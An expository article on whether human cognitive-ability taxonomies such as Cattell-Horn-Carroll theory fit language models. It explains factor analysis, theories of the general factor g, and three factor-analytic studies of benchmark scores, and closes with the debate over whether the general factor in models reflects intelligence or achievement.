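# Whether human taxonomies of cognitive ability fit language models

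## Human ability taxonomies and how factor analysis produces them

An ability taxonomy sorts mental abilities into named categories, such as reasoning, knowledge and memory. Psychologists have built these taxonomies for people since the early twentieth century, mostly by giving many different tests to the same large group and looking at which scores rise and fall together. People who work with language models, the text-trained AI systems behind today's chatbots, use the same terms. They describe one model as strong on reasoning and another as weak on memory, often without asking whether those words refer to distinct abilities in a model.

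The usual image for this kind of question comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from about 370 BC, in which Socrates recommends dividing things at their natural joints rather than hacking through them like a bad butcher. The chemical elements are the standard example of such a division. Once a chemist knows that a lump of metal is copper, many other facts about it follow. "Weed" is a useful category for gardeners, but a botanist who hears that a plant is a weed learns only that somebody doesn't want it there. Ability categories could be of either sort. They could also match natural divisions in people but not in language models.

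### From school marks to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme

Human ability taxonomies start from a pattern that the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904. Children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, even when the subjects had little in common. Marks in classics and French correlated at 0.83, and marks in French and music at 0.57. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1; at 0, a high score on one test gives no reason to expect a high score on the other.) Hundreds of later studies found positive correlations among mental tests of every kind. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) describes it as perhaps the most replicated result in all of psychology.

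Spearman explained the pattern by a single general ability, g, which enters into every test. Others soon noticed that g alone could not explain why vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation (imagining an object turned round). In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed replacing g with several independent "primary mental abilities", but scores on these abilities turned out to correlate with one another. Most researchers settled on a hierarchy that includes both g and narrower abilities.

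The leading version is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It underlies most of the major intelligence tests that psychologists give one person at a time, and AI researchers have even used it to define artificial general intelligence. It has three levels. Narrow abilities, such as spelling or memory for digits, sit at the bottom. Broad abilities, each covering a family of narrow ones, sit in the middle, and most versions put g at the top. These are the broad abilities that matter most for the comparison with language models:

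| Symbol | Broad ability | An everyday test of it |
|---|---|---|
| Gf | Fluid reasoning: solving new problems where learned knowledge gives little help | Work out the rule behind a row of abstract figures and pick the next one |
| Gc | Comprehension-knowledge: vocabulary and general information | Name the object in a picture, or explain a word |
| Gq | Quantitative knowledge: learned mathematics | Solve an arithmetic problem |
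| Grw | Reading and writing | Read a list of words aloud, or spell a dictated one |
| Gv | Visual processing | Choose the drawing that shows the same block from another side |
| Gsm | Short-term memory (newer versions speak of working memory, Gwm) | Repeat a string of digits, forwards or backwards |
| Gs | Processing speed | Cross out every matching symbol on a page before the time runs out |

The middle level grew out of Cattell's proposal, in the early 1940s, to split Spearman's g into fluid intelligence, roughly the capacity to work things out, and crystallised intelligence, roughly the store of what one has already learned. Horn, Cattell's student, extended the list to nine or ten abilities. Carroll then gave it a much broader empirical basis in his 1993 book *Human Cognitive Abilities*, for which he reanalysed more than 460 datasets, some of them decades old, with one consistent method.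 Horn compared the result to Mendeleev's periodic table, a very strong claim that it captured real divisions among abilities.

Horn, however, rejected g, the top level of the table. He held that it was a statistical abstraction that corresponded to no ability or mechanism in the brain, while Carroll thought it probably reflected something biological. The shared name obscures this disagreement. McGrew (2023) reports in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* that the test developer Richard Woodcock brokered the label in 1999 because the teams behind two overlapping test batteries needed a common language. Both Horn and Carroll later complained that it implied a union they had never agreed to. McGrew, who knew both men and worked on the tests, likens it to an arranged marriage and recommends the plural "CHC theories".

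### How factor analysis works

Carroll's method was factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many test scores by a few unobserved variables, the factors. A small example shows most of what it does. Suppose that three tests all depend on one hidden quantity F, and that whatever else affects a score is peculiar to that test. With all scores on a common scale, a person's score on test *i* is

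score on test *i* = λ*ᵢ* × F + (a part peculiar to test *i*).

The number λᵢ is the test's loading, the strength of its link to the factor. Any two tests have only F in common, so the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. If the three loadings are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the correlations are 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for tests 1 and 2, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for tests 1 and 3, and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for tests 2 and 3.

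A researcher observes the correlations but not F, and so has to work backward from the correlations to the loadings. Multiplying the two correlations that involve the first test and dividing by the correlation between the other two tests gives 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. The 0.8 and the 0.7 cancel, leaving 0.9 squared, so the square root is the first loading, 0.9. The same method recovers the other two. Each squared loading is the share of a test's variance (the spread of its scores across people) that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, or about 65% on average.

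With three tests there are three correlations and three unknown loadings, so almost any set of positive correlations will yield an answer. A fourth test makes it possible to check the model, because four loadings must then account for six correlations. If the fourth test has a loading of 0.6, it should correlate with the others at 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42. The products 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.56 × 0.54 must also be equal, and each is 0.3024. Spearman relied on this check. Varied sets of real tests generally fail it, because certain pairs of tests correlate more than g alone can explain.

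Group factors explain the correlation between tests beyond what g predicts. If vocabulary and reading comprehension each load 0.7 on g, then g alone predicts a correlation of 0.49 between them. If the observed correlation is 0.65, a verbal factor on which both tests load 0.4 explains the remaining 0.16. This is a bifactor model, in which every test loads directly on g and also on one group factor. In a second-order model, the tests load only on group factors, and g explains the correlations among those factors. If vocabulary loads 0.8 on a verbal factor that loads 0.9 on g, then vocabulary's indirect loading on g is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Second-order models are stricter because g can influence a test only through its group factor.

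In exploratory analysis, one of the two modes of factor analysis, researchers let the correlations determine which tests go together, but they still have to decide how many factors to keep. A good method for this is parallel analysis, which Horn introduced in 1965. A computer repeatedly generates random scores for the same number of people and tests, and the researcher keeps only the factors that account for more variance than the corresponding factors in the random data. Researchers also have to choose a rotation, which is harder to do on principle. Any solution with several factors can be rotated into endless others that reproduce the correlations equally well, and some of those contain no general factor, so the correlations alone cannot settle whether Carroll or Horn was right.

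In confirmatory analysis, the researcher first specifies which tests belong to which factor, then measures how closely the correlations implied by that model match the observed ones. Studies in this literature often report two measures of fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a baseline in which all tests are unrelated. A CFI of 1 is perfect, and the usual threshold for acceptable fit is 0.90 or 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit per degree of freedom, so adding parameters does not by itself improve the result. An RMSEA of 0 is perfect, and most researchers want a value below about 0.06 or 0.08.

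*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports a one-factor model of four cognitive tests from a large British health project. The model had a high CFI of 0.973, but its RMSEA of 0.078 missed the threshold the researchers had preregistered. They then allowed two of the reasoning tests to share some extra correlation, as the software suggested, and the figures improved to 0.995 and 0.048. This is normal practice, but it means that a good fit can partly result from changes made after looking at the data. Meeting the threshold also shows only that a model is compatible with the correlations, and a rival model may meet it too.

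Many researchers use principal components analysis as a quick substitute for factor analysis, but it can overstate the variance that tests share. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible, including measurement noise and variance specific to single tests. A factor captures only the shared variance. In the same study, the first component accounted for 55% of the variance in the four tests and the general factor for 40%. The overstatement can be large when there are few tests. Four tests that all correlate at 0.36 give a factor that accounts for 36% of the variance and a first component that accounts for 52%. Even if the four tests are completely unrelated, the first component accounts for 25%.

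In human samples, the usual benchmarks are a mean correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 between tests in a varied battery and a general factor (g) that accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance, although Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, allow up to 60% for g. The two benchmarks measure nearly the same thing. If all tests had equal loadings on g, the correlation between any two would equal the loading squared, and so would g's share of the variance. Single batteries vary around these values. In a Scottish sample that took the eleven subtests of the revised Wechsler adult scale, the correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.72 with a mean of 0.42, and g accounted for 48% of the variance.

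### What might produce the general factor

Whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, an analyst can, with mathematical certainty, extract one factor on which every test loads positively. Kovacs and Conway make this an axiom of their theory. Finding a general factor therefore adds little to the finding that the correlations are all positive. That pattern, called the positive manifold, is what needs explaining, and it has at least four explanations.

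Spearman explained the correlations between tests by a common cause. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares the tests to a set of mediocre thermometers, whose readings agree because one real quantity, temperature, affects them all. Nobody has identified the corresponding cause of g, the general factor in test scores. Later defenders of g proposed mental speed or the efficiency of nerve transmission. One promising candidate, the integrity of the brain's white matter, explains only about 10% of the variance in g. Brain injuries also count against the simplest version of the idea. Damage in one place can impair spatial ability and spare verbal ability, and damage elsewhere can do the reverse, which should not happen if a single ability underlies both. Defenders can answer that the damage affects specific abilities lower in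 the hierarchy. Arthur Jensen, the most prominent defender, never considered g a process inside one mind. Differences between people, or between models, need not show how any one of them works inside.

Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman's, showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without a common cause. If people have 100 small skills that vary independently, and each test score is the sum of 50 of those skills chosen at random, two tests will share 25 skills on average and correlate at about 0.5. Because the overlap varies by chance, most pairs of tests will correlate between 0.4 and 0.6. A battery of such tests would yield a strong general factor, well within the human range, even though no general ability underlies the scores. Statisticians have since proved that it is impossible to distinguish this model from Spearman's using correlations among test scores.

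Jensen and his fellow psychologist Hans Eysenck raised other objections to Thomson's model. They argued that some very narrow tests load highly on g, although a narrow test should draw on few skills. They also pointed out that forward and backward digit span often correlate only modestly, although the two must share a great deal. Their third objection was that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, when under Thomson's model it should weaken all of them a little. Van der Maas and colleagues find it "a little uncertain" whether the facts behind these objections are robust. It seems a more serious weakness that Thomson never said what his skills were. His model also doesn't explain why tests cluster into broad abilities, since random draws from one pool produce no clusters.

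Van der Maas and his co-workers have their own explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out independent and help each other grow. A larger vocabulary makes reasoning easier to learn, and better reasoning speeds up the learning of words. They borrowed the equations from ecology, where they describe species that benefit from one another:

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ*/*Kᵢ*.

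Here *xᵢ* is the level of ability *i*, *aᵢ* is its rate of growth, *Kᵢ* is the ceiling it would reach alone, and *Mᵢⱼ* is how strongly ability *j* boosts it. Growth stops when *xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σ*ⱼ* *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*, which is the ability's own ceiling plus the contributions of the others. If two abilities have independent, equally variable ceilings and a mutual influence of 0.25, their final levels correlate at 2 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25²), or about 0.47. If all the influences are equal, the model implies the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. Critics replied that mutualism predicts weak correlations in small children, whereas the general factor appears stable from the age of three. Van der Maas and colleagues answer that the main premise of this criticism is wrong.

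Process overlap theory, by Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, builds on Thomson's model by identifying the skills involved. Every test draws on processes specific to its content, such as verbal or spatial ones, and most also draw on one or more executive processes, such as keeping the goal in mind, ignoring distractions and switching between steps. No single process is used in every test. The executive processes are a bottleneck because strength in other processes cannot make up for failure in them. In the mathematical version, the chance of solving an item is the product of the chances of passing the part that belongs to each domain. Someone who passes the executive part of a spatial puzzle 50% of the time and the spatial part 90% of the time solves 45% of such puzzles, and perfect spatial ability would raise that only to 50%.

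Correlations between tests are lower among people of higher ability (Kovacs and Conway, 2019), and the bottleneck explains this more readily than the other models do. In Kovacs and Conway's account, such people seldom fail on the executive part of a test, so their scores depend mainly on specific skills, which differ from test to test. The theory also led to the prediction, since confirmed, that this drop in correlations would be larger in working-memory tasks than in simple short-term recall. It is weak on the executive processes themselves, which Conway and colleagues concede the original theory treated as a black box. *Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, a reply to the 2016 paper, questions whether processes inferred from mental tests can explain anything at all.

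These theories disagree about what an ability score is. For Spearman, g causes the test results. For the other three, g is an index computed from the results. Kovacs and Conway compare it with socioeconomic status, which summarizes a person's income and education but does not cause them. An index can still be very useful, but on this view an engineer could not raise g directly, because it is only a summary of the results.

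### How settled the human standard is

CHC theory is not quite a fixed standard for assessing language models. Critics have called the evidence for it circular, because the makers of the Woodcock-Johnson tests designed successive editions around the theory and then used the results to confirm it. McGrew accepts this criticism for the early years but calls it moot today. He cites an analysis of six test batteries, with more than 3,900 people, that supported the CHC classification of all but one of 66 tests. This is strong evidence, although McGrew has a stake in the matter, and test writers who have all read the same theory will tend to write tests that fit it.

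The number of categories has also changed. Carroll had eight broad abilities; a later revision has 16, according to *Giftedness*, a 2026 review. Wendy Johnson and Thomas Bouchard argued in 2005 that dividing abilities into verbal, perceptual and image-rotation fits the data better than dividing them into fluid and crystallised. Individual tests can change category too. In his analysis of one battery, Carroll put two tests, picture recognition and picture completion, under visual processing. When McGrew and Carroll analysed 46 tests taken by 1,618 teenagers, the same two tests fell under long-term memory, probably because the larger battery contained stronger spatial tests that shifted the visual factor towards spatial ability. Two number-reasoning tests, designed to measure a form of fluid reasoning, fell under quantitative knowledge.

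Fluid reasoning (Gf) is the most awkward category, and the one people most want to apply to AI. Kovacs and Conway describe it as nearly indistinguishable statistically from general ability (g). In McGrew's second-order analysis of the 46 tests, however, Gf loaded 0.83 on g, less than comprehension-knowledge (0.89), reading and writing (0.88) or quantitative knowledge (0.88). *More than "just 1 g"?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) reports that across the literature Gf is usually the broad ability closest to g, yet the single tests with the highest g loadings are tests of knowledge, such as vocabulary. There is no agreed explanation for this. So if fluid reasoning fails to separate from general ability in a set of language models, the models may resemble people in this respect.

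The most basic criticism, from Conway and colleagues, is that people mistake CHC for a psychological theory of how the mind produces scores on human tests, when it is an excellent model of how those scores vary together. Carroll was more careful than many who cite him. He thought that tests on different factors probably depend on different processes, but he hesitated to conclude that tests on the same factor depend on the same processes.

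### Four tests of a category

Four tests determine whether a human category fits language models, and a category can pass some and fail others. In the statistical analysis, the set of models whose scores a researcher analyses, called the model population, takes the place of the sample of people used in psychology.

A category meets the *grouping* criterion if its tests correlate more with each other than with tests outside it. A general factor doesn't help a category meet this criterion, because it raises all the correlations together. In people, verbal and spatial tests meet it, while fluid reasoning tests meet it less clearly, for the reasons above.

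*Stability* means that the same grouping recurs with new models and new tests. Floyd (2013) compared several human intelligence tests and found that their general factors correlated at between 0.89 and more than 0.95. These figures are less impressive than they look because, as Johnson (2004) points out, any two weighted sums of many positively correlated scores will correlate highly if the weights are positive. For example, if two batteries each have ten tests, with none in common, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.45, the batteries' total scores will correlate at 0.89. Agreement on the categories below g is harder to achieve because no such theorem applies to them, and Floyd found strong agreement on these in most but not all cases.

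*Separability* means that one ability can change without the others. Correlations cannot show this, so a test of separability could distinguish Thomson's 100 skills from a real common cause. The evidence for it in people is good, and comes from aging as well as brain injuries. Fluid ability peaks at around 20 and then slowly declines, while knowledge holds steady or grows through adulthood. Abilities have also changed at different rates across generations. Scores on Raven's matrices, a test of abstract pattern-finding, have risen by as much as 15 IQ points in a generation, while scores for vocabulary and mental arithmetic have risen by two or three points in half a century.

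*Prediction* means that a category score forecasts results on unseen tasks. To justify a separate category, the score should forecast them better than an overall score does. This requirement weakens the case for human broad abilities, because *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that g tends to relate more strongly to life outcomes than anything else analysts can extract from a set of test scores. However, Kovacs and Conway think a profile of separate scores is more informative than a single IQ when the scores differ widely, which happens most often at the top of the range.

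All of this concerns ability, which is what a system can do, rather than propensity, which is what it tends to do. For example, a model that can write a convincing lie may almost never write one.

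## Factor analyses that looked for human ability categories in benchmark scores

The most direct way to test a human taxonomy on language models is to repeat Carroll's procedure with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers have run thousands of models on the popular ones, so large tables of scores exist. Three studies used such tables to look for human-like categories. The first two covered models from 2020 to early 2024, most of them far weaker than the chatbots people use today. These two studies are still worth examining closely because later researchers adopted their method and their published tables are detailed enough to check the conclusions.

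### Three factors from 29 early models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. Andrew Conway, who co-developed process overlap theory, was a co-author. The models ranged in size from 410 million to 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They included OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions.

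Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, slightly above the human range, although a few pairs of tasks correlated negatively. Burnell and colleagues had no theory about which factors to expect, so they ran an exploratory analysis. A procedure that balances fit against simplicity indicated three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, for a total of 82% (the individual figures are rounded).

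The three factors captured 82% of the spread in the scores, but the model fitted badly, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. This can happen because factors that capture most of the spread can still get many individual correlations wrong. Burnell and colleagues attributed the poor fit to the small sample, which is fair, since they had 351 correlations to explain and only 29 models to estimate them from. They also ran a Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, and it put nearly every task on the same factor as before. This is some reassurance about the method, but the analysis used the same 29 models, so it doesn't show whether a different sample would give the same factors.

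To help interpret the factors, the first author, a cognitive scientist, had labelled each task with the ability it mainly tests. Comparing those labels with the factor loadings is the closest the study comes to testing whether human ability categories fit language models.

| Label | Number of tasks | Where the tasks loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | 4 | All on language modelling |
| Comprehension | 9 | Eight on comprehension; one, spotting toxic comments, on reasoning |
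| Mathematical reasoning | 2 | Both on reasoning |
| Fluid reasoning | 3 | Two strongly on reasoning; one, law-school admission questions, at only 0.46 |
| Inductive reasoning | 2 | One on reasoning; one split between reasoning and comprehension |
| Deductive reasoning | 2 | Spread across all three factors |
| Domain knowledge | 3 | Two on comprehension; one, TruthfulQA, on reasoning |
| Commonsense reasoning | 1 | On comprehension |
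| Mixed (MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects) | 1 | Mostly on reasoning, partly on comprehension |

The labels fit well for language modelling, comprehension and mathematics. No factor emerged for knowledge, one of the best-established categories in people. TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, loaded 1.03 on reasoning. It correlated at 0.92 with GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic, but at only 0.50 with WikiFact, which tests factual recall. The two deductive tasks loaded only 0.40 and 0.28 on the reasoning factor, though they would be expected to load most strongly there.

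Burnell and colleagues suggest that a model needs to reason in the moment to avoid the false answers that TruthfulQA invites, and that the factor may mainly represent complex inductive reasoning. The second idea seems strained, because multi-step arithmetic is hardly inductive. A simpler explanation fits their table of factor scores. The two largest InstructGPT models scored 3.58 and 3.11 on reasoning, where one unit is about one standard deviation. The next-highest model scored 1.04, and 23 of the 29 models scored below zero. The top two account for almost 80% of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the factor largely groups the tasks on which two OpenAI models beat all the others. It would then make sense for the factor to include tasks on toxic comments, misconceptions and social bias as well as arithmetic, because OpenAI had trained these models to give answers that people liked.

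Across the 29 models, instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions and answer questions, correlated at +0.44 with reasoning and −0.50 with language modelling. Burnell and colleagues conclude that a change that improves one ability may impair another. If so, this would be evidence that the abilities are separable. But tuned and untuned models also differ in maker, size and age. It is fairer to compare each GPT-3 model with the InstructGPT model of the same size.

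| Model pair | Parameters | Language modelling, before and after | Reasoning, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 2.7 billion | −0.51, −4.00 | −0.57, −0.54 |
| babbage | 6.7 billion | −0.14, −1.65 | −0.57, −0.58 |
| curie | 13 billion | 0.10, −0.99 | −0.44, −0.49 |
| davinci (latest version) | 175 billion | 0.13, 0.47 | −0.02, 3.58 |

No pair shows the trade-off. The three smaller models got worse at language modelling and no better at reasoning, while the largest got enormously better at reasoning and no worse at language modelling. In a way this is better evidence of separability than the correlations, because each score changed while the other stayed roughly the same. However, the small models were probably so poor at the reasoning tasks that their scores had little room to fall, and OpenAI released the members of a pair up to two and a half years apart, so tuning may not be the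 only difference between them. The small models also may not have lost an ability. The language-modelling tasks measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, and a model that has learned to answer questions may be less likely to continue a text in the ordinary way, which would be a change in propensity rather than ability.

Even on a generous reading, these factors do not match the CHC categories. Fluid reasoning and mathematics share one factor, and knowledge mostly falls under comprehension. The third factor, language modelling, has no counterpart among the human broad abilities.

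### Imposing four human abilities on 591 models

A confirmatory analysis tests CHC theory more strictly, because the researcher has to choose the categories before running it. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports a confirmatory analysis of scores from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

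They first had to decide what counts as a separate model. Much of the leaderboard was near-copies, such as one developer's slight adjustment of another's model, and counting each copy would be like testing the same person many times. From 3,862 entries they kept 591, mainly by removing models with very similar scores and then those with very similar names. Two looser selections, of 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave much the same results. Even without duplicates, the sample may still be skewed. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that companies may release only the models that do well in internal testing. He also argues that the factors in both early studies may largely reflect model size.

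Ilić and Gignac assigned twelve tests to four CHC abilities, three to each. One of the four, domain-specific knowledge (Gkn), is closely related to comprehension-knowledge and covers specialised subjects such as medicine or law. Their theoretical model was second-order, with a general factor above the four abilities. The table below lists the tests, with averages computed from the correlations Ilić and Gignac published.

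| Ability | Tests | Mean correlation among its own tests | Mean correlation with the closest other ability's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (Gf) | HellaSwag; GSM8K; 51 elementary-maths questions | 0.55 | 0.74 (Gkn) |
| Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | Three sets of school and college maths questions | 0.67 | 0.70 (Gkn) |
| Reading and writing (Grw) | Winogrande; European history; US history | 0.91 | 0.93 (Gkn) |
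| Domain-specific knowledge (Gkn) | Law and ethics; health; miscellaneous | 0.98 | 0.93 (Grw) |

Only the knowledge tests meet the grouping criterion. The tests in each of the other three categories correlate more closely with the knowledge tests than with one another. Fluid reasoning fits worst, mainly because of HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. HellaSwag correlates at 0.45 with the elementary-maths questions, which are supposed to test the same ability, but at about 0.85 with the knowledge tests and at 0.95 with Winogrande, in which a model works out which noun completes a sentence.

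The statistical software therefore returned negative residual variances for two of the four abilities, which is impossible. In a second-order model, g accounts for part of each ability's variance, and the residual is the part that belongs to that ability alone. A negative residual would mean that g accounts for more than 100% of the ability's variance.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every test of one ability has a loading of *a* on it, every test of another has a loading of *b*, and the two abilities correlate at *r*. Tests of the first ability then correlate with one another at *a*², tests of the second at *b*², and tests of different abilities at *a* × *b* × *r*. Dividing the last figure by the square root of the product of the first two gives *r*. For fluid reasoning and domain-specific knowledge, *r* is 0.74 / √(0.55 × 0.98), or about 1.01, just above the maximum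 possible correlation of 1. The scores therefore don't support treating fluid reasoning as a separate ability, and it was probably one of the two that failed.

Ilić and Gignac then looked for a model that did fit. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly and a two-factor model only a little better. They settled on a bifactor model, with a general factor for all twelve tests and one group factor that combined knowledge with reading. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance and had an average loading of 0.81, compared with 0.50 for the group factor.

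This model had an excellent CFI of 0.984, but only after Ilić and Gignac allowed extra correlation within three pairs of tests, one of them based on the software's output. The RMSEA of 0.089 was still above their threshold of 0.08. They accepted it because another measure of fit was very good and because simulations show that RMSEA can be oversensitive in such cases. That decision is reasonable, but the model is still a description they found after the planned one failed, and nobody had predicted it.

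They offer several reasons why the general factor is so much stronger in models than in people, where it accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. Benchmarks are long, with a median of about 300 questions here, and models don't get tired or lose concentration, so there is less noise to weaken the correlations. The battery was also narrow and entirely verbal. Neither reason seems sufficient, because the six shortest tests still correlated at 0.63 on average, and the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people. Other studies have also found a dominant general factor, including Federiakin (2025), *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that accounted for 75% of the variance, and in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) a first principal component reached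 90% on five benchmarks.

### Whether the theory failed or the labels did

CHC theory could be wrong about language models, but there is also a good case that Ilić and Gignac mislabelled the tests. They concede that their measures of fluid reasoning were "at best, acceptable", since two of the three were mathematical and none resembled the figure puzzles that psychologists prefer. HellaSwag is a doubtful choice too, because learned knowledge helps in predicting how an everyday scene ends. Burnell and colleagues had labelled the same benchmark as domain knowledge in their table of loadings and as commonsense reasoning in their text.

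The mathematics tests have a more basic flaw. The 51 elementary-maths questions under fluid reasoning came from the same MMLU subtest as 41 questions under quantitative knowledge and some questions in another quantitative-knowledge set. The planned analysis therefore had to separate two abilities using questions from a single subtest. Yet the sets of 51 and 41 questions correlate at only 0.35, the lowest figure in the table. This is more likely to be noise than a real division between reasoning and calculation, because both sets are short and models scored near chance on them. They averaged 33% and 31%, and guessing among four options would give 25%.

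Regrouping the tests more favourably yields one clear broad group, but barely separates mathematics from everything else. Moving HellaSwag to the reading and knowledge tests, and the other two fluid reasoning tests to quantitative knowledge, gives seven language and knowledge tests and five maths tests. The seven correlate at 0.91 with one another and 0.64 with the maths tests, so they form a clear group. The maths tests correlate at 0.64 with one another, no more than they do with the other seven. Correcting for the noise in each test, using the reliabilities that Ilić and Gignac report, raises the correlation among the maths tests to about 0.75 and their correlation with the other seven to about 0.71.

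Even the clear group may partly reflect the format of the tests. Five of its seven tests came from MMLU, and the published statistics suggest that the scores on each formed two clusters, as if models either could handle this kind of exam question or were close to guessing. That split would raise the correlations between the tests whatever their subject. However, reading and knowledge would not be unique to models in merging. Ilić and Gignac cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which the two abilities correlated at 0.91.

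This leaves the human category of fluid reasoning largely untested rather than refuted. The leaderboard had no tests of visual processing, short-term memory or processing speed, so factors for these abilities could not appear.

### Two human theories and a newer set of models

The third study is more recent and compared CHC theory with a rival. In *LLMの知能は人間と同様の構造を持つか？* ("Does the intelligence of LLMs have the same structure as that of humans?"), Han, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) ran their own tests on 88 widely downloaded open models instead of relying on a leaderboard. The models came from six families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They were newer than those in the earlier studies but still not the strongest of their time, and 57 of the 88 had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

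Of the 54 tasks, 21 came from AGIEval, which consists of questions from human exams such as the Chinese college entrance exam and the American SAT. Another 27 came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that earlier models had done poorly on. The other six were single benchmarks, including GSM8K and Winogrande.

Han and colleagues compared three ways of sorting the tasks. The first used the same four CHC abilities as Ilić and Gignac. The second used four categories from Bloom's taxonomy, a 1956 scheme that educators use to sort learning goals: remembering, understanding, applying and analysing. Unlike CHC theory, Bloom's taxonomy did not come from correlations between test scores. The third was based on clusters in the scores rather than on a human theory. Each cell in the table gives the CFI, then the RMSEA. Han and colleagues wanted a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06.

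| Sorting | All 54 tasks | AGIEval tasks only | BIG-Bench Hard tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHC theory | 0.462, 0.219 | 0.744, 0.264 | 0.636, 0.244 |
| Bloom's taxonomy | 0.459, 0.236 | 0.983, 0.138 | 0.490, 0.251 |
| Clusters in the scores | 0.757, 0.150 | 0.859, 0.199 | 0.800, 0.186 |

With all the tasks included, both human theories failed badly, by almost the same margin. The clusters failed too, which led Han and colleagues to suspect the benchmarks. So many tasks came from AGIEval and BIG-Bench Hard that the peculiarities of those two collections could have distorted the results. The models also couldn't do many of the tasks in those collections at all.

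Two adjusted versions did better. Bloom's taxonomy reached a CFI of 0.983 on AGIEval alone. The clustering approach reached 0.984 after Han and colleagues replaced the 48 task scores from the two big collections with two averages, which left eight scores. No version came near the RMSEA threshold, and the best value was 0.112. Han and colleagues still provisionally accepted the two adjusted versions, arguing that RMSEA can reject good models when the sample is smaller than 200. No version of CHC theory fit.

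Han and colleagues' results don't show that Bloom's taxonomy fits language models better than CHC. The version of Bloom's taxonomy they took from earlier work covers only nine of the AGIEval tasks, while their CHC model had to account for all 21. Nine tasks have 36 correlations to explain and 21 have 210, so a good fit was much harder to achieve with the CHC model. Sorting the nine tasks by school subject would also give the same three groups as Bloom's categories, and the same fit. "Understanding" contains two English exams, "applying" contains three sets of maths problems, and "analysing" contains four tests of logic and legal reasoning.

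The averaged version is conceptually closer to CHC theory. Han and colleagues interpret its three factors as specialised knowledge and problem solving, reasoning, and common sense with world knowledge. They compare these to domain-specific knowledge, fluid reasoning, and reading and writing in their CHC model. The resemblance is suggestive, but three factors is a lot for eight scores, and the factors were derived from the same scores they were meant to explain. A fair test would apply these three factors to a new set of models.

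The factors found so far have not been consistent across studies. Burnell and colleagues and Han and colleagues each found a reasoning factor, but Ilić and Gignac found none apart from the general factor. Only one study included tests of language modelling, and it found a factor for them. Studies also disagree about what the same benchmark measures. Burnell and colleagues classified GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, as mathematical reasoning, Han and colleagues as fluid reasoning, and Ilić and Gignac as quantitative knowledge. Until researchers agree on which human ability such problems measure, they can learn little from a bad fit about which of their assumptions was wrong.

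### Intelligence or achievement

The general factor is the only result that recurs, and psychologists disagree about what to call it. Gignac and Szodorai (2024) argue in *Defining intelligence* that it may reflect achievement rather than intelligence. They define intelligence, in a person or a machine, as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal. Achievement is what someone has learned to do in a particular field through instruction or practice. Even a hard exam measures achievement if people have studied for it.

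Their evidence comes from how practice affects human test scores. Two students who trained for about 250 hours raised their digit spans from the usual seven or so to 68 and 82. Such gains hardly transfer to other tasks. In another study, training on digits did not even improve memory for letters. People who retake Raven's matrices also get better at the test without getting better at reasoning, apparently because they become familiar with the format and refine their test-taking strategy. A score obtained after practice therefore can't be interpreted in the same way as a first score.

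Gignac and Szodorai write that practice on test material is normal for AI systems. Developers have trained systems specifically on puzzles like Raven's, and one review complained that the standard test's 60 puzzles were too few for training. Language models also learn from so much text that it can accidentally include test questions. Gignac and Szodorai see tentative evidence of a general factor in the results of Burnell and colleagues and in an earlier analysis by Ilić of 1,232 models, in which one factor accounted for 85% of the variance. However, they suggest that "artificial general achievement" may be the better name for it.

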